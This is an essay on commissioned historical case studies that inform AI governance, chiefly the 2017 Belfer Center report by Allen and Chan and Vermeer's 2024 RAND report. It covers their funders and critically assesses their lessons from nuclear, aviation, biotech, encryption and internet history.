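# Commissioned case studies of past technologies for AI policy

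## Who commissions histories of technology for AI policy, and why

In AI policy, a commissioned case study is a study of a past technology, institution or episode that an organisation requested, paid for or set as a project to inform decisions about artificial intelligence. Think tanks, universities, companies and philanthropic funders have produced such studies since 2017, on subjects including nuclear weapons, civil aviation, the internet, biotechnology and finance. Their readers are mostly officials and company staff who have to choose a form of governance for AI, meaning the laws, treaties, standards, norms and organisations that steer how people develop and use a technology.

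One of the earliest of these studies began when Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), asked two Harvard graduate students, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, what nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology could teach about AI. IARPA is the US government body that develops advanced technology for the intelligence agencies. The Belfer Center, a security and science policy institute at Harvard Kennedy School, published their report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in July 2017. The report draws five lessons from the four histories and makes eleven recommendations, each naming the agencies concerned.

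### Starting from a decision

A policy case study begins with a choice that somebody faces now, such as whether to seek a treaty on military AI or whether to make companies submit their models to outside testing. It then examines earlier situations that resemble the current one and finishes with advice. Academic historians, by contrast, usually start from a puzzle about the past, work through archives, and have no duty to give advice. Each technology, institution, agreement or episode examined in a policy study is a case. A lesson is a general claim drawn from the cases and applied to AI.

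The purpose of a commissioned history affects what goes into it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) says he picks out details that illustrate common themes and does not attempt exhaustive histories. The report covers eight decades of nuclear governance in about three pages, largely so that an official can read it before a meeting. But an author who selects details to illustrate a theme can also leave out details that contradict it, and a reader who does not know the longer history cannot tell.

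### Comparisons that were already in use

Funders commission these studies partly because people were already using past technologies to argue about AI. *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law and AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, and Maas calls the list non-exhaustive. Many have nothing to do with history, such as AI as a brain, an alien, a parrot or a pollutant, but others are historical, such as AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, or as the new electricity. Maas also points out that a proposal to copy an existing international organisation implies that AI resembles whatever that organisation was set up to manage.

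Maas argues that such comparisons affect policy, and the evidence he cites suggests a real but limited effect. In an experiment published in 2011, participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures modelled on public health. But most of the second group still favoured law and order.

Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people had already proposed borrowing from how governments and scientists handled them. His report is therefore useful to officials who keep hearing the same comparisons, but fame influenced the selection, so the cases may not be the ones most like AI.

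A few bodies and terms recur in this literature. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. A second model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency through which states agree on common standards for international flight. National regulators enforce those standards.

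Calls to pause some kinds of AI research remind Vermeer of earlier calls to suspend experiments in genetic engineering. The usual reference there is the Asilomar conference of 1975, at which biologists meeting in California agreed on safety conditions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. (The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a meeting on AI at the same site in 2017, so "Asilomar" in a text about AI can mean either.)

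Export controls are laws that forbid selling listed goods and knowledge abroad, or require a license to do so. The US Commerce Department has applied them to the chips that companies need to train frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Export controls try to address the problem of dual use, which means that the same technology has both civilian and military, or otherwise harmful, applications. For example, enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if a state enriches it much further, a bomb.

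### Five arrangements

Only some of this work is commissioned in the usual sense, where a buyer orders a report and an author delivers it. The arrangements differ in how much say the sponsor has over the question, the cases, the choice of authors, and whether anyone else gets to read the result.

The Belfer report is a client study, meaning it was written for a named official or body that set the question. Clients influence such studies mostly by choosing the question. Matheny could decide what Allen and Chan should find out, but they signed the answer and a university center published it. A client may still have a stake in the conclusions. One of the report's eleven recommendations is that four agencies, including IARPA, should receive more money for basic AI research. Recommendations to fund research are very common, and this one is no evidence that Matheny steered the text, but IARPA's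 inclusion is a reason to read it with some care.

Research that an institute starts itself is commissioned only in a loose sense. Vermeer's report, for example, had no outside client. It grew out of a presentation, and two colleagues at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center gave Vermeer the opportunity to speak and write on the subject. The money came from what RAND describes as "gifts from RAND supporters". Both peer reviewers Vermeer thanks were also RAND staff. Under this arrangement, the institute decides everything from the question to publication, and donors exert influence earlier, by choosing which institute to support.

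In a report on its first three years, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, credited its donors with letting researchers pursue important topics "without the constraint of short-term contracts". CSET published a history of stealth aircraft in 2021. That year the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, published a history of the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

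A company that commissions a study can keep more of the choices for itself. Microsoft has twice recruited outside experts to write about fields they knew well. It chose the topic and the contributors, and it published the results. Microsoft also sells AI, so it will be subject to whatever rules its readers write. The experts' knowledge is a partial safeguard, because a specialist with a reputation in aviation safety has little to gain from getting aviation wrong. It protects less against a slanted choice of fields, since each expert is responsible for only one chapter.

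In an open call, the sponsor sets the subject and the price, and strangers offer to do the work. Karnofsky (2023), in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, asked for short studies of standards that protect social welfare, whether companies had adopted them voluntarily or regulators had imposed them. A standard here means a published set of requirements against which someone can check a company or product. Karnofsky listed the standards that seemed most relevant, gave guidance on the form of the studies, and paid for them with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky later posted a collection of the studies whose authors had agreed to make them public. The collection may therefore be incomplete, and an outsider cannot tell whether any missing studies would lead to different conclusions.

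A workshop gives its organisers a different kind of control, since they choose the participants and the history presented but cannot fully script the discussion. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that RAND held with the Long Run Institute, which brings historical research to present-day decision-makers. According to a summary published under the same title by the Centre for Economics, Policy and History (CEPH), the workshop combined history with backcasting, a planning method in which participants imagine a future and reason backwards to the steps that could lead there. SIERC's *New Report* (2025), a notice from the organisation that co-author Laurence Mussio heads, describes the proceedings as the culmination of two years of joint work.

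The table lists the main programs by date.

| Date | Program | Sponsor | Cases | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Belfer Center study by Allen and Chan | Matheny, as director of IARPA | Nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology | Client study with a scored comparison |
| 2021 | History of the Baruch Plan | Centre for the Governance of AI | The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy | History of a single episode |
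| 2021 | History of stealth aircraft | CSET | US stealth aircraft | History of a single technology |
| May 2023 | Open call by Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Standards for companies and products | Paid short studies |
| 2024 | Microsoft's first program | Microsoft | International institutions, including those for aviation and nuclear power | Chapters by outside experts |
| August 2024 | Vermeer | RAND, from donors' gifts | Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Comparison by shared features and themes |
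| April 2025 | Lempert and colleagues | RAND and the Long Run Institute | Earlier technological transformations | Workshop combining history and backcasting |
| 2025 | Microsoft's second program | Microsoft | Testing in medicine, aviation, cybersecurity and other fields | Chapters by outside experts |

### The people and money behind several programs

The same people appear among both the clients for these histories and the leaders of the institutes that make them, Matheny most often. He was the client for the 2017 study, and after IARPA he became the founding director of CSET, which opened in January 2019. He left in February 2021 to lead White House policy on technology and national security, and took over RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) filed with a congressional committee. He was running RAND when Vermeer's report came out, and was still its president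 and chief executive in 2026, according to RAND's *Leadership* page.

Other ties are weaker. Meghan O'Sullivan, the director of the Belfer Center, sits on RAND's board of trustees. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who reviewed a draft of the Belfer study, is a trustee emeritus at RAND and appears among the smaller donors in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). People who work on technology and national security in the United States tend to know each other, so some overlap is unsurprising.

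Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), has supported at least three of the efforts in the table or the institutes behind them. CSET started with a grant of $55 million, and its report on its first three years lists Open Philanthropy first among its supporters. A further round in 2021 brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million through 2025. CSET's list of donors for 2025 does not name the funder. The largest gifts that year came from Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, while Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia gave smaller amounts.

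Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among several projects, including a training program in technology policy, a new center for research on China, and a fund for research to inform policymakers about emerging technology. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift of $6 million, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He assigned it to the center where Vermeer wrote his report.

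The record does not establish whether Open Philanthropy paid for Vermeer's report. The $6 million gift probably came too late to fund the research, since it followed a grant made in July 2024 and RAND published the report on 19 August 2024. The 2023 money is more likely to have funded it, but RAND has other donors and has not named the supporters whose gifts it used.

The open call has the most direct connection. Holden Karnofsky issued it on 26 May 2023, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had taken three months' leave to work full-time on AI safety. The organization's newsletter had said the day before that he would be researching possible safety standards for AI (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Karnofsky said he thought case studies could help a lot in making such standards work. So he had largely decided that standards were worth pursuing and was asking how to make them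 succeed.

None of this shows that a funder dictated a conclusion. Gifts that let the recipient decide how to spend the money are, if anything, poorly suited to that. The overlap matters more when judging how much weight to give agreement between studies. If a Belfer study, a CSET study and a RAND study all recommend the same thing, that is some evidence in its favour, but weaker evidence than if the three groups had never shared a director or a donor.

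## The Belfer Center's scorecard of four military technologies

Unlike most commissioned histories, Allen and Chan's 2017 study for the Belfer Center grades the US government. It scores the government's handling of four earlier military technologies against three goals, then uses the results to advise the government on AI. Allen and Chan state their criteria, so a reader can check parts of the argument against the history. Two of the main lessons need more support than four cases can give.

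### The brief and the four cases

Matheny asked for a "whole of government" study, so the advice covers the Defense Department, the State Department, the National Security Council and several research funders as well as the intelligence agencies. Allen and Chan drew on dozens of interviews and published histories.

They began with AI itself, which they expected to change three things. The first was military superiority, partly because AI would make existing capabilities cheaper. A long-distance delivery drone, for example, might give a weak state or a terrorist group a kind of precision strike that only rich countries used to have. Prolonged hacking campaigns, which took a lot of skilled labour in 2017, might become largely automatic and be sold on the black market. The second was information. Agencies would have more data to analyse, but it would also be much easier to lie persuasively,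 since forged audio and video were getting better and cheaper.

The third was the economy. Allen and Chan thought AI could bring a new industrial revolution, in which population size would matter less for national power. They quoted a prediction by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century.

They therefore predicted that AI would affect national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. The study's cases are those four technologies, under the headings nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech. It concentrates on the early decades of each one's military use, a stage comparable to AI's in 2017.

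All four technologies turned out to matter a great deal, so Allen and Chan's cases can only show how a transformative technology affects a government. They can't show how officials might tell a transformative technology from a disappointing one while it is still new. Researchers could study that question by including failures such as the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States spent about 15 years and roughly a billion dollars trying to build before giving up in 1961. The claim that AI belongs in this group depends entirely on Allen and Chan's analysis of AI.

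### Describing a technology by five features

To compare such different things, Allen and Chan gave each one a technology profile, a description by fixed features. They used five:

- **Destructive potential**, or how much harm the technology can do.
- **Cost**, which affects how many states and groups can afford it.
- **Complexity**, or how much skill and organisation someone needs to make it work.
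- **Dual-use potential**, or how closely the civilian and military versions resemble each other.
- **Difficulty of espionage and monitoring**, or how hard it is to find out what a rival has.

The features matter most in combination. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, but building one requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these are expensive, difficult to run and fairly hard to hide. As a result, few states have tried to build them, and other governments have often noticed those that did. A pathogen can also kill many people, but a laboratory that grows pathogens for weapons may look much like one that makes vaccines.

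Allen and Chan called AI a potential worst case because it might be troublesome on all five counts. It could do great harm, yet be cheap and simple enough for many people to use. Its civilian and military versions would be nearly identical, and a rival's progress would be hard to see from outside. None of the four earlier technologies combined these problems so fully in its early decades.

The word "potential" matters here because AI's many applications do not share one profile. The cost feature in particular has become harder to apply. Companies now spend very large sums to train frontier AI, so its development somewhat resembles a nuclear program. But anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it for almost nothing, which is impossible with enriched uranium. A single entry for cost hides this difference, which directly affects whether a government should guard the factories, the chips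 or the model files.

The profile covers several objections that other scholars later made to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and collected the common objections to it: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks. Allen and Chan's features for dual use and monitoring cover the objections about economic uses and detection. The profile has no feature for disagreement about the risks, though governments that disagree about them will struggle to agree on a rule.

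### Four approaches and twelve grades

The study then describes how the US government managed each technology. Nuclear weapons were an all-out state effort. The government paid for the entire Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and owned its plants. In aerospace, the government led a partnership, funding research and buying aircraft that private firms designed and built.

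Allen and Chan call the approach to cyber technology "seeding and harvesting". The government paid for early work such as the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. It then let universities and companies develop the technology, and later adopted much of what they had made. Biotech was a case of voluntary restraint, because the United States gave up its biological weapons. (Vermeer's later RAND report codes biotechnology differently.)

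The scorecard grades the government on each technology against three goals: preserving US technological leadership, supporting peaceful use and managing catastrophic risk. Allen and Chan awarded five successes, four partial successes, two partial failures and no outright failures, and marked the twelfth cell not applicable. Their grades were lowest for managing catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk is also the hardest thing to grade, because catastrophes are rare. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has gone off by accident. But in January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one from exploding. Someone who considers how close the country came to disaster would grade the early nuclear decades much lower than someone who looks only at results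 and counts them as a success.

Biological weapons are hard to grade for a different reason, which is that American policy could earn a high grade even if Americans' safety earned a low one. President Nixon renounced the weapons for the United States in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or keeping them, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people.

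It is also hard to learn from the scorecard which approach works best, because each approach appears only once. The good grades for seeding and harvesting in cyber technology may reflect a good approach, or computers might have flourished under any sensible policy. Telling these explanations apart would require at least one technology that different countries managed differently, and the study covers only the United States. The scorecard is more useful as a summary of two informed people's judgment and as a reminder to officials that a policy can do well on one goal and badly on another.

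### What Allen and Chan took from the histories

Allen and Chan drew five lessons, one of which is that radical technological change leads governments to consider radical policies. The early nuclear years produced the Baruch Plan, for instance, and Allen and Chan expected governments to consider measures for AI that might be just as extreme, and to enact some of them. Hatz cites them for a related idea, that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most of those proposals still fail. The lesson is a modest and quite well supported forecast of what officials will discuss, but it doesn't help in deciding which of the radical ideas are good.

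Another lesson is that government has to promote and restrain commercial activity at the same time. The main example is the Rolls-Royce Nene, a British jet engine that was among the most powerful in the world when it first ran in 1944. After the war, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell some to the Soviet Union because it was short of money and hoped for better relations with Moscow. Soviet engineers copied the engine and put their version into the MiG-15 fighter. In November 1950, MiG-15s appeared over Korea, where they outclassed most American and allied aircraft. Within a year, American heavy bombers had to stop raiding by day. Allen and Chan conclude that failing to recognise a dual-use technology can cost lives.

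The example shows that a commercial sale can strengthen a future enemy, but it is less clear how much difference this sale made. Soviet engineers had also captured German jet technology and would probably have built their own good engine some years later. The mistake was also Britain's, so it does not bear on the American record graded in the scorecard. For AI, Allen and Chan considered a large digital industry an enormous advantage for the United States, but they described relations between the government and some leading AI laboratories as "fraught with tension" and wanted policymakers to serve both the government and the laboratories.

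Allen and Chan also argue that a country's interests change as a technology changes. When biological weapons became cheaper and simpler to make, the United States moved from aggressive development to restraint. It already had nuclear weapons and a powerful conventional army, so it stood to lose if poorer states could threaten it cheaply. They add that a government can sometimes change a technology's profile on purpose. For example, targeted American investment in stealth aircraft shifted the balance between attack and defence and gave the country a lasting lead.

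The other two lessons are stronger claims about cause and effect. One is that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but governments can manage them. The other is that safety improves when governments set up and fund formal organisations to look after it.

### From the Hague ban to military AI

Allen and Chan base their view of arms races largely on an 1899 treaty about balloons, in which governments that feared bombing from the air agreed to ban it. The treaty was made at a peace conference in The Hague. States soon abandoned the ban, and it did not prevent the air war of 1914 to 1918. Allen and Chan think that AI will be as irresistible to armed forces and spies as aircraft were, and conclude that preventing its expanded military use is "likely impossible".

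The details of the treaty make it a weaker test than this summary suggests. Under *Declaration (IV,1)*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the governments agreed to the ban for only five years. The ban applied only in a war between states that had joined it, and it lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement entered the fighting. It covered dropping projectiles and explosives, so an army could still use a balloon to observe the enemy. The text has no provision for inspection.

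The Dutch Treaty Database lists France, Germany, Russia, Italy, Japan and Austria-Hungary as having ratified the 1899 declaration, but does not list Britain at all. Russia and Japan fought a major war while the ban was in force, apparently without any bombing from the air. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because neither side had an aircraft that could have bombed usefully. The Wright brothers had first flown only in December 1903.

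The ban expired on 4 September 1905. Governments formally renewed it in 1907, though Allen and Chan are right in practical terms that the attempt failed. In a historical note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, Schindler and Toman explain that progress in flight between the two conferences had made many states, especially the great powers, more reserved about the ban. The new ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still technically in force.

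By then most of the major powers had dropped out. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Britain and the United States among the states that ratified the 1907 declaration, but not France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya, which historians usually count as the first air raid by an aeroplane. Italy had not joined the renewed ban, and the Ottoman Empire had signed without ratifying. When the First World War began, Germany had still not joined, and its eventual allies Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire had signed but never ratified. The British foreign ministry's copy of the treaty, FCDO (1910), contains the same escape clauses as the 1899 text, so the ban did not apply to the fighting between the two alliances.

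States accepted a short moratorium on air attack before they could carry it out, and most of the great powers declined to extend it once they could. They did not break a ban under the pressure of war. This still supports part of Allen and Chan's lesson, because it suggests that promises about a weapon are easy to make before it is useful and tend not to last. It provides much less evidence about how a permanent ban with inspections would have fared, since nobody tried one. One rule from 1907 did become permanent. After attempts at a lasting ban on air attack failed, the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that it would also cover bombs from the air.

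The step from aircraft to AI also assumes that AI is just as tempting, and the treaty is not evidence of that. Allen told Wired that some technologies "are so powerful as to be irresistible" and that armed forces around the world had essentially reached this conclusion about AI (Simonite, 2017, *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*). This observation about how armed forces were behaving in 2017 probably supports the argument more than the balloons do. Armed forces have since expanded their use of AI, as forecast, but this does not show that the expansion was impossible to prevent, because governments never made a serious joint attempt.

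### A case of restraint in the same study

Allen and Chan's own biotech case challenges the general claim that states cannot resist a powerful weapon. The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to, and most of the world then joined a permanent ban. The restraint was far from complete. The Soviet program is the largest exception, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why states and companies fail to coordinate, points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime. Still, biological weapons have not become an ordinary part of warfare, as aerial bombing did. The lack of inspections worries people who want similar rules for AI, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that an agreement on military AI without credible verification may add little to anyone's security.

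Some restraint has held without a treaty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists neutron bombs, certain bayonets and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris as examples. The last example looks weaker now, since Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021. The report also notes that even the most successful prohibitions, those on chemical and biological weapons, have failed to stop rogue regimes and terrorists.

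A good reply on behalf of Allen and Chan comes from *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which argues that biological and chemical weapons were easy to give up because they were not very useful. They are unreliable and hard to control, and conventional weapons often work better. AI, by contrast, helps with intelligence analysis, logistics and cyber operations as well as with weapons. It also has great commercial value, so companies would have reason to keep developing it even if armed forces agreed to hold back. The comparison is the author's qualitative assessment, but the point about usefulness is persuasive because it explains why states gave up anthrax and kept bombers, which the Hague case alone cannot explain.

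With this reply, the conclusion holds for military AI in general but not for every military use. Some uses may be as unreliable or as hard to control as a pathogen, and armed forces might lose little by giving those up. Interests can also change. If AI weapons become cheap and simple, as in the worst-case profile, the United States might come to want restraint for the same reason it did with biological weapons. Allen and Chan call outright bans unrealistic and recommend managing the technology safely and effectively instead, but they also ask the government to study which applications of AI it should seek to restrict by treaty. Together, these recommendations imply that states probably cannot keep AI out of warfare but may be able to agree on limits for particular uses. The evidence supports that position much better than it supports the broad statement.

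### Whether safety organisations made the difference

Allen and Chan write that officials in all four cases had to trade safety against performance and responded better to some risks than to others. Safety improved when the government created formal organisations for the purpose and gave them adequate resources, by which they mean money, materials, talented staff and enough authority "to win bureaucratic fights". They therefore suggest that the United States consider setting up organisations to research and promote AI safety across government and industry.

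This may well be true, but the pattern would look much the same if the organisations had done very little. Governments tend to create a safety body after a run of accidents, and the years after an unusually bad period are likely to be better anyway. New technologies also become safer as engineers learn to build them and operators learn to use them. In the 1950s and early 1960s the US Navy founded an aviation safety center, and its accident rate fell steeply. In the same years it introduced aircraft carriers with angled decks, which let a pilot who missed the landing fly off and try again, and it standardised its flying procedures. A history that follows only the safety center would miss the decks' contribution to the fall in accidents.

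The condition about resources also makes the lesson hard to test. If a safety organisation exists and accidents continue, a defender of the lesson can reply that the organisation must have lacked authority. If the accidents are the only evidence of that, no case could ever count against the lesson. The test needs a measure of authority that does not depend on results, such as whether the organisation could ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor without permission.

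A more convincing study would compare similar users of the same technology, such as air forces, navies or countries with similar reactors, that got safety organisations at different times. It would record accidents per flight hour, or per year of reactor operation, for some years before and after each organisation began work, and compare the change with that over the same years among users that did not yet have one. If accidents fell faster where the new organisation was working, and the pattern repeated across several countries or services, the case for copying it in AI would be much stronger. The four cases don't allow this comparison, because they are all American technologies that acquired some kind of safety organisation.

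The design of the organisation also matters, as the nuclear case shows. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for developing nuclear technology in the United States, and it later regulated the safety of civilian reactors. Critics said it could not both promote an industry and police it. Congress agreed, and in 1974 it passed a law that split the commission and gave safety to a separate regulator. Allen and Chan describe the commission as a formal organisation with ample money and authority. Its problem was a conflict of interest, which Allen and Chan do not mention in their lesson. The same conflict could easily recur in a defence department that is trying to adopt AI quickly and keep it safe.

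### The recommendations and their reception

Allen and Chan sort their recommendations under the same three goals as the scorecard.

| Goal | Recommendation | Agencies concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve US leadership | Run war games on AI to spot disruptive military innovations | Defense Department |
| | Fund varied, long-term strategic analysis of AI | Defense Department |
| | Favour research that brings lasting advantages or reduces key risks | Defense Department |
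| | Invest heavily in "counter-AI" for attack and defence | Defense and intelligence agencies |
| Support peaceful use | Increase funding for basic AI research | DARPA, IARPA, Office of Naval Research, National Science Foundation |
| | Issue a formal request for information on dual-use AI | Defense Department |
| | Provide more resources for working with the AI industry | In-Q-Tel |
| Manage catastrophic risk | Study which applications to restrict by treaty | National Security Council, State Department |
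| | Establish dedicated AI safety organisations | Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| | Fund research on fail-safe AI | DARPA |
| | Explore technical ways to counter AI-enabled forgery | NIST, National Security Agency |

DARPA is the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, and NIST is the government's standards institute. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests in startups whose products the intelligence agencies might use.

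The histories support some of these proposals much more directly than others. The advice on safety organisations comes directly from the lesson about them, and the advice to look for lasting advantages fits the stealth example. But the proposals on forgery and counter-AI follow from Allen and Chan's analysis of AI, and would be just as reasonable without the histories of aircraft and the atomic bomb. Most of the proposals are for research, analysis or funding, so an agency would lose little if the lessons behind them proved wrong. Only the proposal for safety organisations would have the government build something lasting on the basis of the four cases.

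The press covered the report soon after its release. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017) led with the report's advice on war games and described a session in which Allen answered Reddit users' questions. Scholars have also used the report, and Hatz groups it with works that propose a national security strategy for AI.

Its effect on the client is harder to trace, because neither IARPA nor the Defense Department appears to have said publicly that it acted on the study. Some later decisions resemble the recommendations. In 2018 the Defense Department founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, although the center's main job was to speed up the use of AI. In 2019 IARPA began a program to detect hidden triggers that attackers plant in AI models. Many other people were urging similar steps at the time, so the resemblance is weak evidence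 of influence. Allen later became the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's director of strategy and policy, which gave him a more direct way to bring these ideas into the department.

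## RAND's matching of AI to four governance histories

In his RAND report of August 2024, Vermeer asks which past technology a given kind of AI resembles and what the governance of that technology suggests for governing that AI, whereas Allen and Chan graded past policies. RAND presented the report as the first publication in a project called "What Is AI Like?". Vermeer covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

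His four cases are nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them because they are well known in debates about AI and because they differ enough to give a wider range of lessons. Besides Altman's call for an AI version of the IAEA, he cites Mozilla's joint statement in favour of openness and the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a pause. He includes encryption largely as a warning, and names nobody who wants to repeat the American government's policy on it.

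### The four histories

American officials at first hoped to keep a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade sharing information on industrial uses with other countries, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. President Kennedy later warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Governments responded with layers of control, including the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, limits on testing, and agreements among suppliers of nuclear material and missiles. Vermeer finds mixed results on disarmament and the risk of war, but clear success in slowing the spread of weapons. Dozens of states could have acquired them, but only ten did, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Atoms for Peace, the American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology from 1953, probably sped up the spread of weapons,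 though it also produced important parts of the system that later restrained it.

The internet began with government money and became largely private. The US Defense Department paid for early work on TCP/IP, the rules by which separate networks exchange data, and two of its designers published the details in 1974. Engineers shared ideas through Requests for Comment, an open and informal series of documents that they still use. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main American research network in the 1980s, encouraged companies to build their own, and stopped funding its network in 1995. Vermeer thinks this might be the best case for a partnership led by the private sector. But governments lost some control. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body that maintains internet standards, once refused an American request to change its protocols to make it easier for officials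 to get lawful access to communications.

Scientists at first succeeded in restraining their own work on genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that a microbe with added DNA could cause cancer in people. A committee of scientists recommended a worldwide pause on certain experiments, and university and industry laboratories observed it. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference, where about 140 participants, including a Soviet delegation, agreed on how to resume the work.

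A later attempt at restraint was less successful. By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a more precise editing tool, and scientists soon called for a pause on making inheritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to the fact that the biologists of the 1970s were a small community discussing technical safety, whereas embryo editing raised ethical questions, involved many more people and had more money behind it.

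### Encryption as a warning

Until the 1970s, encryption in the United States was almost entirely a government activity. Then advances in computing gave companies a reason to protect their data, and academics with NSF funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to persuade the NSF to stop funding such research. According to Vermeer, the agency then warned a professional society of engineers that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings.

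The NSA then discussed the problem in public for the first time. In 1979 it joined the NSF and the American Council on Education in talks with academics, who came to accept that some national security review of their research was legitimate, within limits. That agreement broke down as electronic commerce grew. Over the next two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions and reviewed them before export. Strong products generally failed the review unless they had an exemption for key escrow, which keeps a spare decryption key available for authorised requests. Meanwhile, banks, shops and hospitals needed strong encryption for ordinary online business.

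In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The government lifted most of its restrictions within a few years, under pressure from Congress and free-speech lawsuits. In one of those lawsuits, an appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before it could rule again.

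The export controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption. But determined users, including those who probably worried the NSA most, could still get it. Meanwhile, American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and many people stopped trusting the agency. The controls also weakened security at home, because designers built a weak "export-grade" option into common standards and it stayed there long after the law had changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many web browsers and servers use it.

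The encryption history fits poorly with Vermeer's definition of a governance failure as a broadly adverse outcome "that results from a breach of the existing controls or governance mechanisms". The edited babies are a clear example of such a failure, since a scientist broke the rules and harm followed. With encryption, much of the harm came from companies obeying the rules. Vermeer still calls the episode a failure, which seems right, but an official who adopted his definition would look for leaks and violations and could miss the damage from a rule that everybody followed.

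### The table and the themes

Vermeer compares the technologies on four characteristics. These are all his entries, with nuclear technology and encryption side by side:

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Encryption products | Genetic engineering | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to compete in development | Yes | No | No | Decreasing over time |
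| Controllable physical assets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar, and other studies treat biotechnology as dual use. Allen and Chan's technology profile has similar features, but Vermeer's last row is new, and much of his argument depends on it. Physical assets are things people can count and guard, such as uranium or chips. Nonphysical assets include knowledge, software and model weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

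The last row needs a clearer rule than Vermeer gives. The internet and encryption both depend on computers, yet he enters "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The entries make sense if the test is whether the technology depends on hardware that officials can identify and reach. Internet traffic passes through cables and exchange points in known places, while encryption software runs on any laptop. Vermeer comes close to this test when he warns that control of physical assets may fail if people can make dangerous AI models on general-purpose hardware.

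He also draws three themes from the histories, and the one about physical assets has the best support. The United States tried to protect nuclear knowledge, but leaks couldn't be undone and other countries could always do the research themselves. The controls that worked best were on fissile material, tests and missiles. The history of encryption supports this theme more strongly than Vermeer's account shows. Researchers at a British intelligence agency had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1973 and kept them secret, but American academics reinvented them within about four years.

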